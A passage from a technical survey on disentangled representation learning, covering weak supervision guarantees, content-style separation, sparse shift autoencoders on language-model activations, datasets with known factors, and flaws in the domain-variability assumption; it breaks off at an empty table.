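Such pairs are a form of weak supervision, meaning partial information about the factors instead of full labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out what several forms of weak supervision can guarantee. It splits disentanglement into consistency and restrictiveness. Let *z*_I be the part of the code meant for a group of factors *I*, and *z*_R the rest. Let *e*_I and *e*_R be perfect measurements of the corresponding true factors in an image.

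The code *z*_I is consistent if its factors don't depend on the rest of the code:

E‖*e*_I(*g*(*z*_I, *z*_R)) − *e*_I(*g*(*z*_I, *z*′_R))‖² = 0

It is restricted if the other factors don't depend on it:

E‖*e*_R(*g*(*z*_I, *z*_R)) − *e*_R(*g*(*z*′_I, *z*_R))‖² = 0

*z*′ is a second random draw of the same part of the code, given the part that stays fixed, so the definitions also work for correlated factors. A code disentangles a group of factors if it has both properties.

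| What the learner knows | Example | Guaranteed property |
|---|---|---|
| The factor's value | A measurement of each object's size | Consistency |
| That two images share the factor | Two people wearing the same glasses | Consistency |
| Which of two images has more of the factor | Which of two objects is larger | Consistency |
| That two images differ only in the factor | One room with two wall colours | Restrictiveness |

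The learner has to reproduce the extra information as well as the images. With labels, it generates an image and a value for the factor, which must agree as they do in the data. With matched pairs, it generates two images from the same *z*_I, and both must have the same value of the factor because every real pair does. With ranked pairs, the order of the codes has to match the order of the true values. In all three cases, the rest of the code can't affect the factor.

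None of these three kinds of information guarantees restrictiveness. Suppose every training image is labeled with its digit, and digits lean left and right equally often. A decoder could draw even digits with slant *s* and odd digits with slant −*s*. It would produce the right images with the right labels, so its code for the digit would be consistent. But a user who changed a 6 to a 7 and kept *s* fixed would see the handwriting lean the other way. Pairs that share a slant and differ in the digit expose this error, but matched pairs that share a digit don't, because the slant is flipped in both images or in neither.

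*z*_I is consistent exactly when *z*_R is restricted. In the same example, the labels ensure that changing *s* to vary the handwriting never changes the digit, but they don't ensure that changing the digit preserves the handwriting. This limit applies to any method that labels content but not variation.

Shu and colleagues also proved rules for combining guarantees. If the code is consistent for size and shape together, and for shape and colour together, it is consistent for shape alone. If it is consistent for every factor separately, it is fully disentangled, because each coordinate can then affect only its own factor. A developer can therefore collect a different kind of information for each factor, as long as the information covers every factor. The proofs assume that each image determines its factors exactly and that training matches the data perfectly.

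Tests on the six factors of Shapes3D, with each property scored out of 1, agreed with the theory. Models trained with information about one factor had consistency scores for that factor of at least 0.99 with labels or matched pairs, and at least 0.96 with ranked pairs. The other factors scored at most 0.48. Models trained on pairs that differed only in one factor had a restrictiveness score of 1.00 for that factor.

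Across 864 models, however, consistency and restrictiveness for the same factor tended to rise together, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.85. The supervision didn't require this, so it must come from the networks and how they were trained. Shu and colleagues suspect that this correlation led many researchers to believe that labels on a factor are enough to disentangle it. Labels may often be enough in practice, but the reason is still unknown.

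### What changes within a sequence

Sometimes the way data are grouped provides similar information without anyone labelling a factor. Within a handwritten phone number, the digits change from place to place while the ink stays the same. Across many phone numbers, the ink changes but the same ten digits recur. *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces V3, a method based on this contrast.

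V3 encodes each fragment of a sequence, such as one digit, as a content code and a variation code. It replaces each content code with the nearest entry in a codebook, a short list of learned vectors. It then measures the average distance between pairs of codes within a sequence, and between the averages of different sequences. Writing *C* for content and *V* for variation, the method requires four ratios to be large:

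*C*_within/*C*_between, *V*_between/*V*_within, *C*_within/*V*_within and *V*_between/*C*_between

Each ratio has a penalty, such as max(0, 1 − *C*_within/(*rC*_between)), which falls to zero once the ratio reaches a chosen threshold *r* between 5 and 15.

The method assumes that the data is already cut into fragments, that content elements don't overlap as notes in a chord do, and that content changes faster than variation. If a sequence showed one digit at many angles, V3 would presumably treat the angle as content. Wu and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it uses no labels for content or style, but it does use information about which fragments belong together. Fragments from one phone number are close to matched pairs that share an ink colour.

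The codebook was tested by matching its entries to the true content labels and counting how often they agreed. The table compares V3 with the better of two other methods that use no labels.

| Data | Content | Codebook entries | V3 | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn phone numbers | Digit | 10 | 89.2% | 71.0% |
| Synthesised instrument notes | Pitch | 12 | 99.8% | 27.5% |
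| Cartoon characters | Action | 18 | 98.5% | 82.0% |
| Photographed house numbers | Digit | 20 | 47.6% | 26.0% |
| Recorded speech | Speech sound | 80 | 24.7% | 10.8% |

V3 did well on the three artificial datasets, which fit its assumptions closely, and much worse on photographs and recordings. More than half of the house numbers used in the photographs have only two digits, so the model rarely gets many different digits in one style, and shadows can change the style within a number. In speech, some information about the content also leaked into the variation code, which is supposed to describe the speaker's voice. A linear classifier identified the speech sound 52.1% of the time from the content code and 40.4% of the time from the variation code.

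Wu and colleagues support the four constraints with experiments but do not prove that the constraints determine the factors. Dropping a constraint had unpredictable effects. Without the requirement that content vary more than variation within a sequence, the score for finding images of the same digit by their content codes rose from 83.2 to 96.3. On the instrument notes, the same change lowered the score from 89.9 to 26.0.

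### Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

Matched pairs are hard to collect for text, because two sentences rarely differ in exactly one known respect. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs that differ in several unknown concepts at once. One pair describes a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic one, so three concepts change while the shape and the object stay the same.

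The method works on a language model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. It assumes that the activations *z* are a linear function of the underlying concepts *c*, or *z* = *Ac*. Subtracting the activations of two texts then removes everything they share:

*z*′ − *z* = *A*(*c*′ − *c*)

A sparse shift autoencoder encodes this difference as a list of changes and rebuilds the difference from the list. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero changes.

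Limiting each pair to one changed factor removes the ambiguity that rotation causes. Suppose that half of the pairs differ only in language and the other half only in grammatical gender. In the correct code, the difference between the two members of a pair has one nonzero entry. Rotating the code by 45 degrees turns a difference of (1, 0) into two nonzero numbers, which breaks the limit. The rotation is therefore detectable, whereas a cloud of normally distributed points looks the same after any rotation.

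The proof needs three more assumptions:

- Each concept that varies has its own effect on the activations, which no combination of the others can imitate. The activations must therefore have at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts.
- The pairs are diverse. For any varying concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them include changes in all the others. This fails if two concepts always change together, but it can hold even if all but one of the concepts change in every pair.
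- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, and the changes together cover every direction in the space of concepts.

If the limit also equals the true average number of changes, the best solution recovers all the varying concepts, but not their order or scale. Without the limit, the same data determine the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, by measuring how strongly the learned coordinates correlated with labelled concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. They compared the method with GemmaScope, a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on single activations, and with a linear probe that uses the labels.

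| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words that differ in one of two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophantic and other answers | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusals and other answers | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The gain is clearest for correlated concepts, where a method that uses single texts can easily merge two concepts that usually occur together. For refusals, the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the probe shows that the activations contain much more information about refusal than the method recovered.

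In practice, these coordinates are used for steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations to change what it writes. A vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines on this test.

The experiments depart from the theory in some ways. The number of varying concepts is unknown in real text, so Joshi and colleagues used as many coordinates as the activations have. In a separate check, adding coordinates beyond the true number substantially lowered the match with the labelled concepts but made steering more accurate. The main tests also used existing datasets of contrasting texts. The researchers suggest that users could pair any two texts at random, but two random texts may differ in so many concepts that the limit on changes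 becomes much less informative.

### Recovering a factor and naming it

A guarantee that holds "apart from order and scale" doesn't identify which coordinate of a sparse shift autoencoder represents, say, language and which represents gender. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each steering vector in turn and reading the model's output to see what changed. Activations often have a thousand or more dimensions, so this could take a thousand trials. In their own test on gendered pronouns, they instead picked the coordinate that correlated best with gender labels.

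V3 also needs a person to name its symbols because, as Wu and colleagues note, the method doesn't learn what they mean. Its codebook may have a separate entry for every digit, but the entries are arbitrary vectors, so computing the accuracies in the table requires using the true labels to match entries to digits.

With the supervision that Shu and colleagues studied, a person names the factor before training by deciding what to label or compare. The type of supervision determines how much is known about the factor's scale. Labels for object size give a coordinate in the units of the labels. Ranked pairs show which direction means "larger", but not how much larger. Matched pairs that share a size give neither a direction nor a unit, so the user has to move the slider to find out which way the object grows.

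## What does it take to know the factors in advance?

Anyone who labels a factor, or collects pairs of images that differ in it, has to know beforehand that the factor exists. Many methods start from a ready-made list. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, write that "we assume the target factors of variation are known in advance", and they note that most earlier methods do the same. A list of this kind is fully useful, both for controlling a generator and for preparing a model for new data, only under four conditions:

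- The list is complete, so nothing outside it changes the data.
- Someone has measured the value of every factor for every datum.
- A person can set each factor without changing the others.
- Together, the factors account for the shift of interest.

Let *f* be the factors on the list and *r* everything else that affects an image, so that *x* = *g*(*f*, *r*). The list is complete if *r* has no effect. It accounts for a shift if the images that go with any given factor values stay the same:

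*p*_test(*x* | *f*) = *p*_train(*x* | *f*)

Training and test data then differ only in how often each combination of values occurs.

A list of factors can account for a shift between domains without being complete. Ghifary and colleagues created their domains by rotating the same digits to different angles, so a list that contains only the angle covers the whole difference between domains, even though it leaves out stroke thickness and slant. A list that is complete for the training data can still miss a shift. If every training scan came from one scanner, the scanner would not appear as a factor until the model was given scans from another.

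### Scenes with every factor under control

Computer-drawn datasets meet the first three conditions because the programmer chooses the factors and the program has no other inputs. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) compares the most common of these datasets with its own, MPI3D.

| Dataset | Factors | Images | Kind of image |
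|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 737,280 | Flat white shapes |
| Shapes3D | 6 | 480,000 | Computer-drawn rooms with one object |
| MPI3D | 7 | 1,036,800 in each of three versions | Simple drawings, realistic drawings and photographs |

The photographs in MPI3D show a robot arm holding a 3D-printed object. Three cameras at different heights take the pictures, a turntable changes the background colour, and black sheets keep out stray light. *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations* (2020) lists 6 object colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 backgrounds and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. The researchers photographed all 1,036,800 combinations. They also made sure that no object's axis of symmetry lined up with a joint, because if a cone had turned around its own axis, the picture would have stayed the same and nobody could have read the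 joint's position from it.

The drawn and photographed versions of MPI3D have the same seven factors with the same values, so any difference between them must come from outside the list, for example from colour errors in the lens or the way real surfaces reflect light. Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models and found that codes learned from drawings separated the factors poorly when applied to photographs. Using the drawings to choose a method and its settings worked better. On the photographs, the choice that did best on the realistic drawings beat a random choice 72% of the time, and the choice that did best on the simple drawings did so 78% of the time. A list of factors can therefore be complete for each set of drawings and still omit what changes between drawings and photographs.

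Recording every combination also quickly becomes impractical. The dataset in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), which shows a robot finger pushing a cube, also has seven factors, but with finer steps, giving about 1.52 billion combinations. It includes rendered images of one million of them, or about 0.065%, and 1,809 real photographs with measured factors.

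Newer datasets use more realistic scenes. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) supply about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from 24 simulated scenes, including robots and road traffic. They say that researchers previously had to choose between realistic tests and precise evaluation. Their simulations reduce this conflict, but the images still come from a program whose inputs someone wrote down.

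### Labels from people

For ordinary photographs, people have to list the factors and then judge every image against that list. CelebA, the most widely used dataset of labelled faces, has 202,599 photographs with 40 yes/no attributes each. A labelling company supplied the values, but nobody published how it produced them.

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 photographs to test how consistently people can judge such attributes. The two disagreed about eyeglasses in 3 photographs, smiling in 141, "young" in 169 and high cheekbones in 512, which is about as often as if they had labeled at random. They agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes.

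For those 12, the researchers checked CelebA's own labels against values that two people had agreed on. The "yes" labels were often much less reliable than the "no" labels:

| Attribute | Wrong among "yes" labels | Wrong among "no" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Grey hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |

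Some of these errors probably come from vague definitions, such as how long stubble must be to count as a goatee. Others may be there because the company saw the full photograph, while the researchers judged a version cropped to the face, which can cut off a necklace. The best face generator of Melistas and colleagues also controlled baldness and beards worst. It was trained on CelebA, so faulty labels may be part of the reason.

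High agreement can hide poor labels when an attribute is rare. CelebA contains the same face more than once, and Wu and colleagues found 5,068 such pairs. Let *p* be the share of "yes" labels among them. If the company had assigned labels at random with that frequency, the two labels in a pair would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so a fair measure of inconsistency is

(pairs that differ) / (5,068 · 2*p*(1 − *p*))

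The score is 0 for perfectly consistent labels and about 1 for random ones. For baldness, 25 pairs differ, compared with about 297 for random labels, so the score is 0.08. For pointed noses, 860 pairs differ, compared with an expected 2,026, so the score is 0.42. *MAAD-Face* (2020) puts the average accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%.

Even with better labels, the list of 40 attributes would be incomplete, because it leaves out the lighting, the background and the direction of the head. Researchers also cannot vary the attributes one at a time, because the dataset contains only the faces that happened to be photographed.

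In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) tried to make a more general list. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds and household objects. Annotators compared each photograph with three typical images of its class and ticked any of 16 differences that applied, including pose, background, colour, texture and partial view. They covered 50,000 validation images and 12,000 training images, with one annotator per image.

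To check whether the list was missing anything, the researchers also asked for the main difference in one word. The 20 most common answers, such as "grass", "close-up" and "side-view", all fitted one of the 16 categories. This is useful evidence, but rarer factors would not appear in the top 20, and words fit broad categories more easily. For example, "grass" and "trees" both count as background. A tick for background records that the setting is unusual for the class but not what it is, so it wouldn't be enough to control the setting of a generated image.

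Some factors are also too rare or too closely linked to each other to study separately. Annotators ticked pose for 39,862 of the 50,000 validation images but brighter lighting for only 95. Large objects are more often cut off by the edge of the picture, and images with an unusual pattern more often have an unusual colour.

An incomplete list can still help diagnose a classifier. The researchers kept only the main difference for each image and looked at the mistakes of one vision transformer, a widely used type of image classifier. Texture, objects blocking the view and unusual subcategories were each about twice as common among those mistakes as in the validation set overall. A developer can use this to decide which images to collect next. The pattern doesn't establish that texture caused the mistakes, because an image with an unusual texture may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

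### Labelling some factors and pooling the rest

*DisUnknown* (2021) avoids the need for a complete list of factors. Its method assumes labels for all factors but one, and groups everything unlabelled into that last factor. For handwritten digits, the digit is labelled and the handwriting style is the unlabelled factor.

Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder produces a code for the pool, and a generator rebuilds the image from this code and the labels. Since the labels supply their factors, the code has to contain everything else. The generator also produces images from the same code with false labels, and a classifier predicts the true labels from these images. If its predictions are correct, the information must have come from the code, so the encoder is trained to make the classifier fail.

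The obvious way to do this is to make the classifier's loss, −ln *p*, as large as possible, where *p* is the probability it gives the true label. But this loss has no upper limit, so the encoder could concentrate on fooling the classifier very badly on a few images. The method instead minimises

−((1 − *q*)/*q*) · ln(1 − *p*)

where *q* is how common the label is in the training data. This quantity is never below zero, so the encoder can gain only a limited amount from any one image.

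The second stage trains a new generator to combine factors from different images. The first-stage encoder stays fixed and checks that the pooled factors in the new image match those of the source image. Shu and colleagues identified that labels for a factor don't ensure that changing it leaves the others alone, and this check addresses that gap. In an experiment on Shapes3D, the researchers pooled one colour, such as the wall's, and varied all the labelled factors. The pooled colour stayed the same in every image. When they replaced the colour's code with random noise and dropped the check, the colour stayed the same in only 56% to 69% of images.

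Pooling more factors did little harm to the labelled ones. The researchers moved the six factors of Shapes3D into the pool one at a time until only the object's colour was labelled, and the mutual information gap for that colour stayed between 0.94 and 0.99. These scores are not comparable with most others because the researchers measured the gap between the two factors that a code carries the most information about, instead of between two coordinates. On MNIST the method scored 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative they tested, but on pictures of chairs it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.28.

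The drawback of pooling factors is that they are "treated as a whole without individual controllability". For faces, the researchers labelled identity and head pose but left facial expression in the pool because it is hard to label precisely. A user can copy an expression from one face to another but has no separate control for raising the eyebrows. If new data differed in one of the pooled factors, the model could store the difference in the pool but would have no label or scale for it. The method also draws its false labels at random, which assumes that any combination of labels is possible.

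Jung and colleagues' method requires a different kind of knowledge. It needs no labels, but its user has to know whether the factors are attributes of the whole scene, such as its style, or separate objects. The method mixes the codes of two images and trains the encoder so that the mixed code produces a realistic image. For attributes, each part of the new code must come from the same position in one of the two original codes, because a face can't have two noses. For objects, any parts can be combined, because a scene can contain any selection of objects. On Shapes3D, the DCI disentanglement score was 0.887 with the attribute rule and 0.127 with the object rule. The researchers note that the factors in real data may be unknown, or more complicated than either kind.

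### Five known inputs in a light tunnel

Even when researchers know the factors exactly, a method that has to discover them may fail to do so. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested this with a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. The experimenters control five inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of two polarising filters between the lamp and the camera. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) reports that the full apparatus measures 41 variables, of which an experimenter can set 32. Even in this system, then, the researchers chose which variables to treat as factors.

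The physics is simple. The three lights affect the pixels almost linearly, except where the image is overexposed, and the filters multiply the brightness by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is a small constant for the light that passes even through crossed filters. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, so overall brightness cannot reveal each angle separately. Reflections from the filters' frames supply the missing information by creating a halo whose shape depends on both positions.

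To confirm that the images contain enough information to recover the inputs, the researchers trained a small network on 5,000 images labeled with the correct inputs and tested it on 500 others. Its predictions explained 97.6% of the variation in the inputs. On a second set of images, which the researchers recorded as a sequence over time, the figure was 91.4%. They warn against comparing these results directly with those of methods that never see the correct values, but the results rule out the possibility that the inputs are invisible in the images.

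The researchers then tried one method from each of three families. None used the true input values during training, although each used some other information about them. For each method, they also used a simulator that produced noise-free images and sensor readings from the same inputs.

The contrastive method compares data from different settings. It received 10,000 images from the ordinary setting and 10,000 from each of five others, in which the experimenters had shifted the average of one input. The score pairs each input with a different coordinate of the learned code, choosing the pairing with the highest average correlation:

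MCC = max over pairings of (1/5) Σⱼ |corr(input *j*, its coordinate)|

The method scored 0.891 on simulated images and 0.285 on real ones, where 1 is a perfect score. It also estimates which inputs influence which others. It made 2 errors on simulated images and an average of 7.6 on real ones, with results that varied widely between runs.

The researchers trace this drop to noise. The lamp controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera and the sensors in a complicated way, and the sensors add their own errors. The simplest kind of noise is additive, *x* = *g*(*f*) + ε, where the random part ε is independent of the inputs. In the tunnel, the filters change the relative strength of the two sources of noise, so the image must be written as *x* = *g*(*f*, ε). The theory behind the contrastive method allows for additive noise, but the program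 assumes none. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard for the method to detect which input shifted between settings. This is a good explanation, but the simulated images came from a neural network and may differ from the real ones in other small ways. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the explanation more directly.

The multiview method is designed to recover factors that two kinds of measurement share, in this case camera images and readings from other sensors. It recovered the three lights well when the sensor readings depended only on them. It failed when the second measurement was the angle of one filter, even though that measurement was almost identical to the factor it was meant to recover. The part of the model that processes images had not learned the angles, although the same network recovered them almost perfectly when the researchers trained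 it on the correct values. The results were similar on simulated data, so noise was not the main problem here.

The last method, CITRIS, was trained on a sequence of 80,000 images and a record of which input the experimenters had changed at each step. It assigns each part of its code to one input, and that part should predict only that input. On real images, the parts explained an average of 9% of the variation in their own inputs, while the most that any part explained of an input it wasn't assigned to was 62%. On simulated images, the figures were 12% and 64%.

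Gamella and colleagues cannot rule out that different networks or more data would have helped the last two methods. The experimenters also chose how the inputs depend on each other, so the test provides little evidence about whether assumptions about those dependencies hold in nature. Success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere, but failure there suggests that a method would struggle with most real systems, which have more factors, less control and at least as much noise.

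### Shifts made to order

Another approach is to generate the shift. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) use concept sliders, which are adjustable changes to a generator's weights, to turn an ordinary picture of an ImageNet class into a snowy or cartoonish one. They trained a separate slider for each combination of 100 classes and 14 shifts. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as painting, graffiti and plush toy, and six are weather conditions, such as heavy snow, fog and sandstorm. Each shift has five severities, from 0.5 to 2.5, plus the unchanged image at 0. Existing photographs rarely allow this control over severity, because they usually show a scene either with snow or without it.

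The control is only approximate. The researchers measured the strength of each shift with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Raising a slider by 0.5 strengthened the shift in 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at severity 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. The slider value is therefore a generator setting that doesn't measure how much snow the picture contains.

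A strong shift can also destroy the content. With enough snow or cartoon style, a saxophone may no longer be recognisable, so failing to name it is not a classifier error. To remove such images, Dünkel and colleagues combined four checks. Two compare the image with written descriptions of the class, with and without the shift, and two compare it with the unshifted picture. The filter discards an image that fails at least two checks. On images that people had labelled, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 65% for a filter that used only CLIP's match with the text. The simpler filter caught slightly more of the bad images but discarded 36% of the good ones, which would have made classifiers look more robust by removing hard cases.

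The researchers generated 420,000 images and kept 192,168. People checked 300 of these and judged that 3 no longer showed the right class. The benchmark keeps an image only if its whole series passes, so it leaves out the objects that a shift most easily makes unrecognisable.

Tests of more than 40 classifiers showed that the ranking of models can depend on how severe a style change is. In a comparison of several types of network, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the others under a mild painting style but more under a strong one. A test with only one level of painting style could therefore favour either the transformer or the other networks, depending on the level. For the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every severity.

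Classifiers tended to fail suddenly when the cartoon style reached a severity of about 1.5, whereas they failed gradually as the snow increased. This may be because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class, so beyond a certain point, a change meant as variation may look like a change of content.

### Why "snow" and "another hospital" are not single factors

The hardest condition to meet outside the laboratory is that the factors account for the shift, which is why Zhang and colleagues limited DDG to two blocks. People usually name a shift after its most obvious feature or the place where it happens, but such a name, like the domain label "hospital 3", doesn't list what differs.

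Snow whitens the ground, reduces contrast, covers parts of objects and changes which objects appear outdoors. Collections of snowy photographs also differ from other collections for reasons unrelated to weather. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated images with OOD-CV, a dataset of real photographs with labelled types of shift. A classifier trained on OOD-CV's ordinary images correctly classified 70.3% of its snowy photographs and about 95% of the generated images up to severity 1.5. Its accuracy on generated images fell at higher severities but was still above 70.3% at severity 3. The researchers suspect that the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise, and they found examples in which the object was partly hidden or cut off. If so, some of the accuracy loss attributed to snow in OOD-CV has other causes.

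Generated snow has a similar problem, because a slider learns whatever the image generator associates with the phrase "in heavy snow", which may include more than snow. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data leave other differences in the images, so a classifier's failure is not always due to the shift they named.

A hospital is an even broader label. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues quote a 2021 study of systems that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The systems looked accurate but failed when tested in new hospitals, because they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease.

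Suppose a classifier is 10 percentage points less accurate at hospital B than at hospital A, and the hospitals differ in their scanners and in the age of their patients. If the two effects simply add up, then

(effect of scanner) + (effect of age) = 10

The scanner, the patients' age, or both could account for the 10-point loss. Thousands more images from the same two hospitals would not help if every scan at B still came from B's scanner and age group. The cause matters for a hospital C with B's scanner and A's patients, where the loss would be 10 points if the scanner is responsible and zero if age is. Finding the cause requires comparing images that differ only in scanner or only in age, so someone has to record both as well as the hospital's name. Even those labels may not be enough if staff at the two hospitals also position patients differently and nobody has recorded it.

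## How can labelled domains separate content from variation?

A domain label, such as a hospital's name, gives less information than a list of factors. It can still help separate a content block from a variation block if content follows the same distribution in every domain and only the variation changes. This is easiest when the data also contain pairs of images with the same content.

### Pairs with the same content

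Suppose a researcher takes an image *x* and changes only its variation to get a second image *x*′. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that enough pairs of this kind determine the content block. An encoder gives each image a content code *ĉ*(*x*) with coordinates between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖*ĉ*(*x*) − *ĉ*(*x*′)‖² − *H*(*ĉ*(*x*))

The first term is zero only if the two codes in every pair match. If the code depended on a variation factor, the codes in some pairs would differ. The entropy *H* is highest when the codes of different images spread evenly over the whole range, so maximizing it stops the encoder from giving every image the same code. Since the encoder can't use variation to spread the codes out, it has to use content, and the proof shows that the best code keeps all the content.

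The theorem requires a smooth, invertible decoder and requires every variation factor to change in some of the pairs, though several factors may change together. In a test with five content and five variation variables, a predictor recovered the true content from the learned code with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect, even when content influenced variation.

Suitable pairs are harder to make with images. The researchers rendered seven kinds of object, such as a teapot and a hare, and created the second view with ordinary image edits. With small random crops alone, the code predicted the background colour almost perfectly, but it predicted the kind of object no better than guessing. Background colour is probably the easiest way to recognise two crops of the same picture. The score for the kind of object was 0.14 with crops alone, 0.42 with colour distortion alone and 1.00 with both.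 When the researchers instead changed positions, rotations or colours in the rendering program, the score was always 1.00.

*SplitJEPA* (2026) extends the paired approach to both the content and variation blocks without a decoder. Its pairs include recordings of a robot pushing a cube, which share the task but differ in execution and surroundings. Its theorem shows that the method recovers content and variation up to a rotation or reflection within each block, provided no direction in the variation block stays fixed across all pairs.

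### Matching content across domains

Most collections have no such pairs. A set of cat photographs and a set of dog photographs rarely contain a cat and a dog in exactly the same pose. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, therefore rely on the distribution of content. In domain *n*, an image is

*x* = *g*(*c*, *s*), with *c* drawn from *p*(*c*) and *s* drawn from *p*ₙ(*s*)

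The distribution of content is the same in every domain, so it has no subscript. The model is trained to find a content code that also has the same distribution in every domain, without being given matched pairs of cats and dogs.

Iliescu, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Domain and Content*, use a discriminator to separate content from domain. They take the content codes of two groups of images and split each group at random. The discriminator compares two of the resulting sets and estimates whether they came from the same group. The encoder learns to prevent the discriminator from telling the groups apart, so that the content codes no longer reveal the domain.

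A content code that is the same for every image would also pass this test. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that some earlier VAEs let this shared code become uninformative because they rebuild the image only from both codes together. Others do not prevent the shared code from retaining information about the domain. Their method rebuilds each image twice, once from the shared code alone and once from both codes. A classifier tries to predict the domain from the first reconstruction, and the encoder is trained to make it fail.

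Even an informative code can match content incorrectly. If all ten digits are equally common, a program that translates upright digits into rotated ones could turn every 7 into a 3 and every 3 into a 7, and the overall mix of digits would still be right. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) shows this kind of failure on MNIST, where several methods that match only distributions turned a 7 into a different rotated digit. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2024) attributes such errors to measure-preserving maps, which rearrange the members of a distribution but leave the distribution unchanged.

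### A rotation that matching cannot detect

Let the content of an animal photograph be two numbers: how far the head turns to the right, and how far it tilts up. Suppose they are independent and standard normal, and that the variation *s* describes the animal's appearance. A faulty model could store the content as

*ĉ* = *R*(θ(*s*)) *c*

where *R* rotates a point in the plane and the angle θ depends on *s*. A rotation leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, as in the example of slant and stroke thickness, so *ĉ* is standard normal for every value of *s*. It has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the variation.

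The model can also reproduce every image by using the decoder

*ĝ*(*ĉ*, *s*) = *g*(*R*(−θ(*s*)) *ĉ*, *s*)

which undoes the rotation before drawing. Suppose θ is 0 degrees for one cat and 90 degrees for one dog. The cat is looking to the right, so *c* = (1, 0) and *ĉ* = (1, 0). To draw the dog in the cat's pose, a user keeps *ĉ* and replaces *s*. The decoder now turns (1, 0) back by 90 degrees and gets (0, −1), so it draws a dog looking down.

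The fixed rotation of slant and thickness mixed individual factors, but the rotation here changes with *s*, so it mixes the two blocks. Domain labels don't reveal this rotation. According to *DSReg* (2026), a method can recover the true factors of a normally distributed latent code only if it uses information from outside the code's distribution, and that information must change when the factors rotate.

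### What domain variability has to exclude

Theorems about unpaired data rule out such cases with an assumption called domain variability. Let *A* be any set of combinations (*c*, *s*) of content and variation that has positive probability in every domain. Unless *A* consists of certain contents with every possible variation, its probability must differ between at least two domains.

The rotation violates this assumption. Let *A* contain every combination for which the first coordinate of *ĉ* is positive. For any fixed *s*, these contents fill half the plane, and *s* determines which half. Each half has probability ½, so *A* also has probability ½ in every domain. Adding domains, or making their variation differ more, doesn't change this.

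Kong and colleagues argue that when there are many domains and they differ enough, the chance of finding a set with equal probability in all of them is "very slim". This is reasonable for a set chosen in advance, but the assumption covers every set, and some sets break it. If content is continuous and independent of variation, we can choose, for each value *s* of the variation, a group of contents that has probability ½ and changes with *s*. The set of all these pairs of content and variation has probability ½ in every domain. Read literally, the assumption is therefore false under these conditions, which hold in several of the theorems that use it.

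Weakening the assumption to cover only sets that a smooth encoder can produce doesn't help, because the rotation is smooth. Other distributions don't solve the problem either if there are two or more independent, continuous content factors, because one can convert the factors to normal variables, rotate them by θ(*s*) and convert them back, as in the proof by Locatello and colleagues. The theorems follow from their assumptions, but they do not establish that distribution matching recovers content in this setting.

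Matching can still work in practice. In a simulation, Kong and colleagues used two standard normal content factors, so the undetectable rotation was possible with any number of domains. The R² between the true and learned content was 0.59 with three domains, 0.74 with five, 0.84 with seven and 0.85 with nine. These data violate the assumption of their theory, although they regard the results as confirming it. A more likely explanation is that training this network tends to produce simple decoders, and a decoder that undoes a different rotation for each *s* is more complicated. Nobody has shown that this tendency is strong enough for matching to work in general.

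### Three sets of conditions

Besides domain variability, the published theorems make different assumptions about how content and variation are related.

| Work | Relation between factors | Domains needed | What the theorem recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
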